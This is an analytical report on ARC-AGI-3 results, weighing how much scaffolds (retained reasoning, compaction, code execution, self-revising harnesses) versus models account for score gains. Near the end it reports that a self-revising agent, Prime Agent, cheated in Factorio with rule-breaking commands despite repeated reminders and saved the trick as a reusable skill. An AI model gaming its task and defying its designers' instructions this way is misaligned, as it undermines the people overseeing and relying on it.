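Agents in PRO-LONG often wrote simulators anyway. In m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze. GPT-5.5 wrote rules for how the blocks moved, added new variables as later levels introduced switches, and searched the possible pairs of positions. It found routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, the same coding agent averaged 34%.

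When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, with a sandbox for running code, the model built a separate set of tools for each game. These included grid parsers, models of the game's state, search programs, planners and notes. For more complicated games, it wrote small software libraries.

Astra extended its tools as it played tu93. It started with maze_solver.py, which found paths through the maze. It then wrote combat_solver.py to add the rules for fighting guards, and patrol_solver.py to handle moving patrols. Another program, sync_state.py, compared predictions with what happened in the game. Astra had arrived at much the same loop of observing, simulating, checking and planning that Rodionov's prompts had spelled out for earlier models.

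PRO-LONG supplies the log and the ability to run code, and both help considerably. The people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Unseen games and few moves

The best evidence that a system can handle tasks new to both its model and its designers comes from the semi-private games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% in a scaffold that also preserved its earlier reasoning. The systems tested on the public games may be just as adaptable, but their near-perfect scores don't establish this because their developers could study the games.

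Even the hidden games leave some doubt, because the semi-private ones could leak during testing and a developer could train a model on many similar games, as the foundation believes happened with the grid puzzles. But the hidden games are harder to prepare for because they differ so much from the published ones. As far as outsiders can tell, Astra with its scaffold meets the first mark of adaptability.

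Astra also needed little experience of each game. With its highest reasoning setting and the scaffold that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

Astra needed few moves, but the comparison with people somewhat favors the AI. Testers earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for saving moves, so they probably used more moves than people need when they try to use few. People also think much less between moves. The median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, while the median run in Rodionov's later experiments took almost four and a half hours. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 in basic pay for each game a person attempted.

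A more important limit is that these games are deterministic and closed-ended. ARC Prize cautions about this and doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. Each level has a definite goal, and the same move in the same state always has the same effect. The world-model agents depend on that consistency, because it means a single wrong prediction is enough to show that the simulator needs repair.

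Suppose instead that a door opened 90% of the time. A simulator that always predicted the more likely outcome would have a 0.5% chance of matching 50 recorded attempts (0.9^50), so an exact replay check would almost certainly reject it. An agent would need a simulator that predicts probabilities, and it would need many more attempts to test that simulator. Courtis and colleagues say that extending OPINE-World to random or continuous environments would take significant changes. A player of ARC-AGI-3 can also use one action to restart a level after a fatal mistake, but such restarts are rarely possible outside games.

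## How much of the gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model?

With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games using one scaffold and 99.9% using another, so the scaffold must account for most of the difference. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% with the weaker scaffold, so the model must matter a great deal too. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by holding either the model or the scaffold fixed and changing the other.

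### Changing what the model can remember

ARC Prize calls its two scaffolds the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every model the same kind of plain-text record, which contains the grids so far and the model's visible replies. It deletes the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model has to work the game out again each turn from the record, including any notes in its replies. When the record passes 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deletes the oldest turns. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record can hold at most 42 grids, while the human baseline for the longest public level is 578 moves.

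OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tests two settings that the company uses in ChatGPT. Retained reasoning lets a model see its own earlier reasoning on later turns. Compaction replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting them. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. It reasoned less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Sol also cleared all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test.

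OpenAI had a commercial interest in this result, since the settings are features of its programming interface. It also reported only their combined effect, so we can't tell which setting mattered more. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings so that comparisons between companies are fair. Both positions are reasonable, because testing models under identical conditions makes a ranking fair but can underestimate what a model does in the products people use.

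ARC Prize reported GPT-6 Astra's results with both scaffolds. The Provider Adapter retains reasoning and uses compaction, much like the setup in OpenAI's own test. The table gives scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies, and the total cost of each run to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
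|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none in the Adapter. With effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Adapter also cost less at every setting. On the games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, ARC Prize found that the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished more than three times as fast. Repeated sampling raises scores by using more computation, but the Adapter raised them while using less, because the model didn't have to repeat work.

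Compaction presumably accounts for most of the gain in the bottom row. With effort set to none, a model should have little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the Adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps, without private reasoning, it worked things out in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

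TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had also published. The two scores come from different scaffolds. Moving from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness adds 55 points, and then switching Astra to the Adapter adds another 37.

Even this split depends on the order of the two changes. Sol gained only 25 points from similar settings, and that was on the easier public games. If the scaffold had changed first, the model would probably get more of the credit. The benefit of each depends on the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain.

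### Which losses of memory do the damage

The Standard harness and the Adapter differ in several ways at once. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) investigated which kinds of forgetting make an agent fail, starting with short artificial episodes. In each episode, the model sees a fact, works through routine steps, and then has to pick the option that matches the fact from a list of ten. In some versions, it can use a step to look the fact up again. The scaffold keeps either the full history or only the latest 24,000 tokens, which no longer include the fact when the model has to choose.

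With the full history, OpenAI's low-cost model GPT-6 Luna was right in all 200 episodes of each version. With the shortened history, which left out old context, it was still right in all 200 when it could look the fact up. When it couldn't, it was right in only 15 of 200, a drop of 92.5 percentage points to about the level of guessing. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast, with 200 right answers when it could look the fact up and none when it couldn't, because it chose no option instead of guessing.

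A model can't report a fact that it can no longer see, but losing the fact did not reduce its success when it could observe the fact again. It looked the fact up, which took some extra work.

Lencevicius also tested the Standard harness's sentence inviting models to repeat any information worth carrying forward. It raised Luna's success in the hard case only from 7.5% to 28.5%. The notes contained the fact in 21.5% of episodes, and Luna used it in all of those. The difficulty was choosing what to write down before it was clear what would matter.

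An unfamiliar game produces many facts of this kind. A player works out a rule by comparing several moves. If the scaffold then deletes both the moves and the rule, the player has to make more moves to work the rule out again, which lowers the score under RHAE.

To see how much each loss matters in the games themselves, Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games with four scaffolds, each designed to differ from the previous one in one component.

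| Scaffold | ft09 | sb26 | r11l | cd82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Summaries instead of deletion | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Summaries, no invitation to take notes | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

The gap between the Standard harness and the Adapter is about 63 points. Replacing deletion with summaries closed 86% of it, although the model still never saw its earlier reasoning. Lencevicius then removed the invitation to take notes, which the Adapter lacks, and the score fell by 27 points, or 43% of the gap. Adding retained reasoning then raised the score by 36 points, or 57% of the gap. Notes and retained reasoning may partly substitute for each other, since both carry forward conclusions the model has already reached.

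Lencevicius warns that these shares are not firm. Each figure comes from one run per game, and two runs of ft09 in the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. The 57% for retained reasoning depends on a replacement run of ft09 in which the model was not invited to take notes. Using the earlier run, which scored 71 before a technical error ended it, would cut the share to 35%. Lencevicius also chose games with a large published gap and raised the length limit on summaries partway through the study. The evidence that summaries help is somewhat more consistent, because scores rose in all four games, though by only five points in r11l.

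Gemini 3.8 Flash cleared two of that game's six levels whichever scaffold it used, whereas all ten of ARC Prize's human testers finished the game. Better memory can preserve a rule the model has worked out, but it doesn't help if the model never works the rule out.

ARC Prize has run the same model on all 25 public games. In the Standard harness, the model cleared 83% of the first and second levels it reached, compared with 94% in the Adapter. From the fourth level on, it cleared 58% and 84% of the levels it reached. The gap should widen like this if forgetting causes the failures, because a longer game gives the model more to forget. But Lencevicius cautions that these rates are largely another measure of how far each run got, since a run stops at the first level the model fails to clear.

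The same distinction may explain some results from programming, where an agent can usually reopen a file or rerun a test. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan et al., 2026, cited by Lencevicius) compared five ways of managing an agent's context. The choice mattered more when the context window was small, mainly because good management kept the window from overflowing. Giving the agent a way to recover deleted material did not improve accuracy, perhaps because the agent could already get most of it from the files.

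Coding agents can still benefit from better records. Wang and colleagues (2026) built a layer called Ledger that turns an agent's history into an explicit description of the task's current state. They report that agents using Ledger resolved more issues at lower cost on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

### Changing the model instead

Rodionov's later study of world-model agents makes the opposite comparison as well, since it tests several models with the same scaffolds. It covers four versions of a scaffold built on Codex, each with more requirements than the last:

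- The textual variant asks the agent to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- The executable variant also requires an executable world model.
- The simplification variant adds regular prompts to simplify the world model.
- The verification variant adds templates and programs that check the world model against the recorded moves.

Rodionov ran each version on the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort.

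| Variant | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, xhigh | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | 34.2% | 40.7% | 58.9% | 72.5% |
| Executable | 33.5% | 44.7% | 51.2% | 69.7% |
| Simplification | 30.6% | 53.1% | 58.4% | 73.1% |
| Verification | 39.2% | 53.7% | 65.6% | 74.8% |

Averaged over the four variants, switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added about 24 points at either effort level, and raising the effort added about 14 points with either model. The full verification scaffold beat the plain textual one by 2 to 13 points but used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens.

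Rodionov had expected the variants to differ more. With GPT-5.5, requiring the agent to maintain a simulator lowered scores unless the setup also included checking programs or prompts to simplify, presumably because writing the simulator took effort away from playing. The prompts to simplify helped in every setting except the weakest, GPT-5.4 at high effort, where they lowered the score by three points. An agent that doesn't yet understand a game may damage a half-correct program by tidying it up.

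Chance could account for some of these differences, because each agent played each game once. In r11l, for example, GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort scored 4.8% with verification and 90.6% with the textual variant. That 86-point gap moves the average over 25 games by 3.4 points, more than the total difference between those two variants at that setting. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the better model's advantage, because it appears for every variant at both levels of effort.

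GPT-5.6 Sol narrowed the differences further. At maximum effort, the textual variant cleared all 183 public levels and scored 96.0%, compared with 98.8% for the verification variant, at less than a third of the token cost. The textual variant used 10,111 moves, 41% fewer than the human baseline total. The verification variant still helped at the next lower effort setting, where it cleared every level and the textual variant left five unfinished.

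The scaffold matters substantially even for a strong model. Even the textual variant gives the agent a shell, Python, files that last for the whole game, an uninterrupted conversation, and prompts to analyse its failures. The same model at the same maximum effort scored 13.3% on the same games in the Standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, compared with 96.0% in Rodionov's textual variant.

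The three tests differ in prompts, action limits and other details, so the extra 58 points don't measure the value of any one component, but running code and keeping files probably account for much of the gain. Rodionov's variants all had these tools and differed only in how the agent was required to use them. The study is therefore good evidence that a capable model doesn't need detailed instructions about how to model a game, but it doesn't show how well the model would manage without tools.

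Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report a similar score of 95.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a scaffold that does require executable world models. Their score is somewhat inflated because they took games that had scored below 80, reran them at a higher effort setting, and kept the better result.

### Small models

The best-known small-model entry is "The Duck", by the research group Tufa Labs. It won the first milestone prize, which covered entries up to the end of June, in ARC Prize's 2026 competition on Kaggle. Entries have to run offline with openly available models. The Duck used Qwen 3.6 27B, a model small enough to run locally, and let it play by writing and running Python. The model could view the board as an image or a grid of characters, or zoom in on part of it.

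Like the Standard harness, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages when the context window fills up. But it also carries a structured note from turn to turn that contains the model's current account of the game's objects, the game's goal and the effect of each action. The model's conclusions can therefore remain available after the scaffold has deleted the moves that led to them.

Tufa Labs attributed its progress to better base models and to letting the model see images. According to ARC Prize, the team found that the model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it improvised. Similarly, the third-placed entry did best with all of its author's extra components switched off, including one that chose between several proposed moves. A later competitor added one layer at a time to a scaffold based on the Duck. Lencevicius reports that almost every layer left the score at or below where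 it started, within the noise between runs.

All three winners of the second milestone prize built on the Duck. Many competitors found the basic scaffold worth copying, but few additions to it helped. Once a model can run code, see the board properly and keep its conclusions, the next improvement may have to come from a better model.

ARC Prize's announcement of the first milestone gives no score for the Duck. Tufa Labs later won the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to results ARC Prize released on December 4. That entry may have differed a good deal from the June version, in its model as well as its scaffold.

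Even so, 72.56% is far above the scores that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for smaller commercial models: 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 2.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and 5.8% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All three do well on static puzzles, scoring between 61% and 82% on ARC-AGI-2. Tufa's scaffold may not account for the whole difference, because competitors can also train their models for the task, while ARC Prize tests commercial models without modification.

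### Did the scaffold create the ability or uncover it?

These experiments show that both the scaffold and the model matter. They are less useful for testing whether a model with little fluid intelligence could become adaptable inside a loop. That test needs a model that is clearly weak at new problems, and a low score in the Standard harness doesn't establish that weakness. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, even if they could reason.

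GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor example of a weak reasoner. It had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory, when it scored 7.8%. OpenAI also notes that it beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. When a better scaffold raised its score, the natural explanation was that the official test had failed to measure an ability the model already had.

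GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are better candidates. On their own, both scored below 0.5% on the hidden games, but with Rodionov's textual variant they scored between 34% and 73% on the public games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. Most of the rise can't be due to the public games being easier, because GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Standard harness, scored less than twice as high on them as on the hidden games, whereas GPT-5.5's score rose more than a hundredfold.

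Prior exposure could explain part of the gain, since GPT-5.5 came out after the public games. But it doesn't explain all of it, because the model had the same training when it scored close to zero.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 looked almost incapable of learning a new game, but they learned many once they could run code and keep a record. This is the strongest evidence in this report that a scaffold can turn a poor performer into an adaptable system. But the models still did the difficult part, because Rodionov's scaffold contained no rules for any game and they had to propose every theory about how a game worked. They must have had some ability to form such theories. ARC Prize's analysts had seen signs of it in GPT-5.5, which often mentioned the right idea without acting on it.

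The 2025 definition of fluid intelligence counts the improvement from extra computation, but in the Adapter, the loop of acting and writing supplies much of that computation even with reasoning effort set to none. A run at that setting still involves many calls to the model for each game, along with visible replies and summaries. Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort and at most 99.9% with more. Treating the first score as the result of minimal computation would put Astra's fluid intelligence at about three points, even though it had just learned 55 games that its developers had presumably never seen.

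A proper test would run a range of models on hidden games with and without the same scaffold, including some models that fail at unfamiliar problems even with good memory and tools. If the weakest models gained little, the scaffold would mainly be uncovering ability the models already had. Lencevicius's runs of r11l suggest this, as does the fact that the prompts to simplify hurt GPT-5.4's performance, but these results involve only one game and one setting.

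### Scores in late 2026

ARC Prize now publishes results for both scaffolds. The Adapter column uses ARC Prize's listed score for Claude Fable 5.2, which presumably comes from the Adapter because it is well above the model's Standard score.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |
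| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 points |

With the Adapter, the four models score within three points of one another and close to the maximum, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish them. In the Standard harness, their scores are more than 30 points apart.

The models themselves also improved quickly, as the Standard scores show. The best score was 0.5% at the benchmark's launch in March. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model in July, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% by the end of the year, still without tools or retained reasoning.

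The scaffold changed slightly in that time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* links to a revised prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes forward. Lencevicius's results suggest that such an invitation can help a lot. But the invitation can't explain most of the improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July with much the same Standard harness.

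Part of the improvement may come from better note-taking. ARC Prize singled out GPT-6 Astra's notes for their precision and density, and a model that records the right facts loses less when the scaffold deletes the rest. Good note-taking could explain why Fable 5.2 gains the least from the Adapter, although its high Standard score also leaves it the least room to gain. If models keep getting better at taking notes, they will depend less on a scaffold for memory.

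## Do the people who design the scaffold supply the adaptability?

ARC Prize uses a minimal scaffold for its standard scores partly because someone who understands a game can write that understanding into the code around the model. A score from such a scaffold measures the designer's intelligence along with the model's. If most scaffolds depend on their designers in this way, a model with a scaffold is adaptable only as long as people keep adjusting the system to new tasks.

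### Overfitting to games and to a kind of game

Overfitting means fitting a system so closely to familiar cases that it does badly on others. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two forms. In task-specific overfitting, the designers know which games they will test the system on, and train the model or shape the scaffold to suit them. In domain-specific overfitting, they haven't seen the test games but know what kind to expect, so they might train a model on thousands of similar games or fill the prompt with strategies for ARC-AGI-3.

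The foundation's replay program scores 100% on the public games by repeating people's moves, which is an extreme case of task-specific overfitting. It doesn't need a model, and on a hidden game it would have no moves to repeat. Hidden games give much less protection against domain-specific overfitting. A prompt with instructions to expect an easy first level, try every key once and look for a bar that counts down the remaining moves would help the agent even in games the prompt's author had never seen.

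The foundation also hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that engineered scaffolds do well on games their designers have seen, but that this success doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

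That conclusion doesn't follow from these two games, because neither was among the three that the researchers had worked with. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* calls tr87 a known environment, but the foundation itself describes the 97.1% score as successful transfer. The failure on bp35 may simply reflect the game's difficulty, since few human testers finished it either. An unrelated scaffold from the company Symbolica, which also used Opus 4.6, scored 69% on tr87 and 0.2% on bp35.

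### The dispute over Symbolica's score

Symbolica announced its result on March 25, 2026, the day the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched. Its *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that its scaffold scored 36.08% on the public games for $1,005, while Opus 4.6 alone scored 0.25% for $8,900. In the scaffold, a main agent passes work to four subagents, which are separate calls to the model with their own instructions. Fox and colleagues list them as an Explorer, a Theorist, a Tester and a Solver, and all four add to a shared database of hypotheses and findings.

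In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the user lairv relayed Symbolica's statement that the scaffold wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. A former developer of Agentica, the software kit Symbolica had used, answered that the kit is general but each application needs its own tools and instructions. The developer thought it was worth finding out how well an agent does with a good interface and no solutions. Other users objected that Symbolica had used the public games, which are meant for development.

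Both sides described the scaffold accurately. It combined a general kit with specialised prompts, so it fits the foundation's definition of domain-specific overfitting. But those prompts may not have contributed much. When Fox and colleagues rescored Symbolica's runs under the current rules, the result was 39.0%. Their own scaffold, PRO-LONG, reached 42.4% with the same model, using a prompt of about 30 lines and no subagents.

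After OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, Chollet said more clearly which scaffolds are acceptable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds that developers build to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. He also accepted that companies would be tested with different settings, as long as they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now allows both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which uses such general-purpose settings.

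This line depends on why people built a feature rather than how much engineering went into it. People designed compaction too, but someone designing a way to summarise long conversations can't build in the rules of an unknown game. The line therefore excludes the kind of help that would make a score misleading.

### Scaffolds that know little about the task

Comparing PRO-LONG with Rodionov's first world-model scaffold gives an estimate of how much detailed instructions improve scores. PRO-LONG's prompt has 30 lines, while the prompt for Rodionov's scaffold had around 600. With GPT-5.5 and at most 500 actions per game, Rodionov's scaffold scored 45.1% on the public games, compared with 41.2% for PRO-LONG. The four-point difference is about as large as the uncertainty in PRO-LONG's average.

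General tools mattered much more. The same coding agent scored 24.0% without PRO-LONG's log of past moves. Fox and colleagues then gave the agent the log and added tools one step at a time:

| Tools available with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Adding text search | 27.2% |
| Adding Python | 38.3% |
| Adding writing and editing files | 41.2% |

The log apparently helped little until the agent could search and analyse it with code. None of these tools contains information about a game.

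The designers still matter. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent scaffold, to the games and let it use memory and run code. With Opus 4.7, it scored only 5.2%. PRO-LONG scored eight times as much with Opus 4.6, an older model. The tests differed in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that results depend heavily on how a scaffold records the past and presents it to the model. PRO-LONG's designers supplied a way to keep and search evidence, but the agent still had to work out the rules from that evidence.

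Other general scaffolds have since done better with a stronger model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open-source agent-building kit that finished every level with Opus 5, using a shell, text search and file operations. The model wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. Strands calls this the same minimal scaffold its customers use. That is a little generous, because its developers added PRO-LONG's log and a program that turns the board into text. NVIDIA first used its AVO system to write software and speed up code for graphics chips, then adapted it to ARC-AGI-3. Strands reports that AVO scored 100% with Opus 5.

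All these scores come from the public games, so they could reflect task-specific overfitting. The Kaggle competition rules this out by scoring entries on private games that entrants never see. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, but its scaffold may still have relied on its designers' knowledge of what ARC-AGI-3 games are like.

### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

If the designers supply the adaptability, a system should stop adapting when they stop working on it. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continual Harness* by having the model do the designers' work. They began with Gemini Plays Pokémon, in which designers watched Google's models play on a livestream and rewrote the scaffold when the play went wrong. For Pokémon Blue, which the system finished in May 2025, the designers wrote specialised subagents by hand, including one for finding paths and one for boulder puzzles.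 In later games, they gave the model general tools for running code and defining subagents, and the model built its own subagents.

Continual Harness automates the rest. The agent starts with an image of the screen, a text map of the area around the player, the game's buttons and a generic prompt. It can edit four parts of its scaffold: the prompt, the subagents, a memory of facts, and a library of skills, which are reusable routines such as a pathfinding program. At regular intervals, the Refiner, a separate call to the same model, checks the recent record for signs of failure, such as walking in circles or tools that crash, and revises all four parts. The game then continues from where it was.

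Suppose the player keeps walking into a ledge that can only be crossed downwards. The Refiner might add this rule to the memory and repair the path-finding program so that later routes go around such ledges. In the actual runs, the best navigation programs at first produced routes nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible, but the excess soon fell below 10%.

The benefit of Continual Harness depended heavily on the model. The table shows the share of 31 milestones that three versions of Gemini 3 reached in Pokémon Emerald, with a fixed minimal scaffold and with Continual Harness. For Flash, the table uses the only variant of Continual Harness that did slightly better than the minimal scaffold in Karten and colleagues' tests. This variant started with a scaffold from an earlier run and kept revising it.

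| Model | Minimal scaffold | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% for the same cost or more |

The weakest model got worse when it could rewrite its own scaffold. Karten and colleagues call this a "capability floor", below which the loop can't start. The designers gave all three models the same machinery, so the machinery can't be what made the Pro model adaptable. This pattern also fits the view that scaffolds mainly bring out ability a model already has. Human designers still contributed, though, as a hand-built expert scaffold needed fewer button presses than Continual Harness, mostly because it handled battles and long conversations in the game's gyms better.

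Pokémon is a poor test of how models handle novelty because their training data surely includes a great deal about it. The blog post *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) also reports a test on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The Continual Harness agent scored 20.54% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hermes, another agent that can save skills, scored 8.25% with the same model and interface, at seven times the cost. Saved skills produced 62% of the actions in Continual Harness, while Hermes kept writing similar programs from scratch.

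Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness, 70 against 64, but it used 15.3 times as many actions as the human baseline on the levels it completed, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness. The comparison of action counts is somewhat unfair because the experimenters stopped Continual Harness whenever it passed five times the baseline on a level but set no such limit for Hermes. The scores are less affected, since a level that takes more than five times the baseline earns less than 4%. Continual Harness's designers made three changes for this benchmark, such as running the Refiner after each completed level, so people were still revising the process by which the system revised its own scaffold.

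### What Prime Agent's 95.5% measures

Prime Agent, a scaffold from the startup Prime Intellect, combines this kind of self-revision with a permanent Python session in which the model can run code and start subagents. The agent can edit notes that supplement its base prompt, but not the base prompt itself, and it can undo a bad revision. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Prime Agent* that the scaffold raises the ARC-AGI-3 score from 30% to 95.5%.

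Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* identifies the model as Opus 5 and reports scores of 95.0%, 95.2% and 95.5% on three runs. It mentions 183 levels, which shows that these were the public games. The 30% appears to be the 30.2% that ARC Prize published for Opus 5, and ARC Prize uses only hidden games for its official leaderboard. If so, the 30% and the 95% come from different games as well as different scaffolds.

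It isn't clear which set is harder. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a score of 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones, and explains the difference by saying it designed the public set to be easier. But ARC Prize now calls the public set harder in its testing policy. A gain of 65 points is probably too large for the choice of games to explain most of it. However, Karten and colleagues say they include the official score for context and that it doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. They used it because their own run of Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored lower.

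We also can't attribute the gain to self-revision, because Karten and colleagues didn't run the games with it switched off. Strands reached 99.95% with the same model and no Refiner. Prime Agent also borrowed its task prompt from PRO-LONG. With a model as strong as Opus 5, running code and keeping a full record may be enough.

Self-revision had a clearer effect in Factorio, a game about building automated factories. Prime Agent discovered commands that put resources directly into its machines, which breaks the game's rules. It used them despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved the trick as a skill. Nobody had supplied this solution. The designers had built the self-revision loop to make the system better at the game, and the system used it to adapt in a way they had tried to prevent.

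### Letting a search design the scaffold

Automated design takes more of the work away from people. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a model writes new scaffolds as programs, tests them and builds on the best. The scaffolds it found also did well on other tasks and with other models. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine applied a similar search to a coding agent's own code. With the model's weights fixed, the agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench problems rose from 20% to 50%.

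By 2026, researchers were comparing different scaffold designers. *Self-Harness* (2026) contrasts scaffold design by human engineers with Meta-Harness, where a stronger agent improves a weaker agent's scaffold. In Self-Harness, the agent starts with a minimal scaffold and improves it itself. Tests with three models on command-line, software and app-use tasks produced different scaffolds for different models.

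That suggests a scaffold can also overfit to a model. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a scaffold that a search had improved using Opus. With Gemini, the improved scaffold scored 68.41, while the original scored 73.89. The search had presumably made changes that suited Opus but hindered Gemini. The researchers propose keeping a record of what the search learned, so that the search can continue with the new model instead of starting again.

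An automated designer can also overfit to tasks. The software company Agno reports runs that scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but explains that the agents used lessons they had saved in earlier runs. One run with Gemini 3.7 Flash started with lessons from GPT-5.6. These scores therefore don't measure adaptation to something new, even though no person had to write down the answers.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) treats scaffold design as a constrained problem, not only as a matter of maximizing the score on a small set of development tasks. *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trains the procedure that adapts the scaffold, then tests it on entire benchmark families held out of training. This tests the objection that scaffolds are domain-specific much better than new games in a familiar format do.

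Writing a good revision and using one may also be different abilities. *Harness Self-Evolution* summarises a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that neither ability reliably predicts the other, or how well a model does the underlying tasks. In Continual Harness, Flash-Lite had to do both, so its failure doesn't show whether it wrote bad revisions or couldn't follow good ones. If it wrote bad revisions, a stronger model could write them instead, as in Meta-Harness.

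### When scaffold ideas move into the model

The foundation predicts that the best general ideas from today's scaffolds will be built into models, as step-by-step reasoning was. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, that technique began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3. OpenAI then developed it internally and released it as part of a model, o1.

Karten and colleagues have shown one way this can happen. They had Google's open Gemma 4 models play Pokémon Red inside Continual Harness, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to correct their weaker moves, and trained them on the corrections. The trained models advanced through the game, while the untrained ones never got past their starting milestone. Because the corrections came from a stronger model, the result is weak evidence that a model can improve entirely by itself.

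Rodionov's first scaffold required the model to build world models, and GPT-6 Astra built them without being told to. OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar loops, or the ability may have come from better general training in programming.

"Human-supplied" is a poor description of an ability when ideas can move from the scaffold into the model. Step-by-step reasoning would count as human-supplied when it was in the prompt and as the model's own once it was in the weights, though people came up with it either way. Human learners also get their methods from others. A chemist who was taught to change one thing at a time in experiments can still use that method to discover something the teacher didn't know.

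A more useful question is how often a person has to step in. The replay program needs someone to record new moves for every game. Symbolica's prompts had to be written only once for a whole kind of game, and a log with a Python interpreter can serve for many kinds of task. This question is close to Chollet's own test, since The Decoder reports that he contrasts general intelligence with an automation tool that will always need human intervention for each new task. A scaffold that people write once and that then handles new tasks without them passes that test for the kinds of task it covers.

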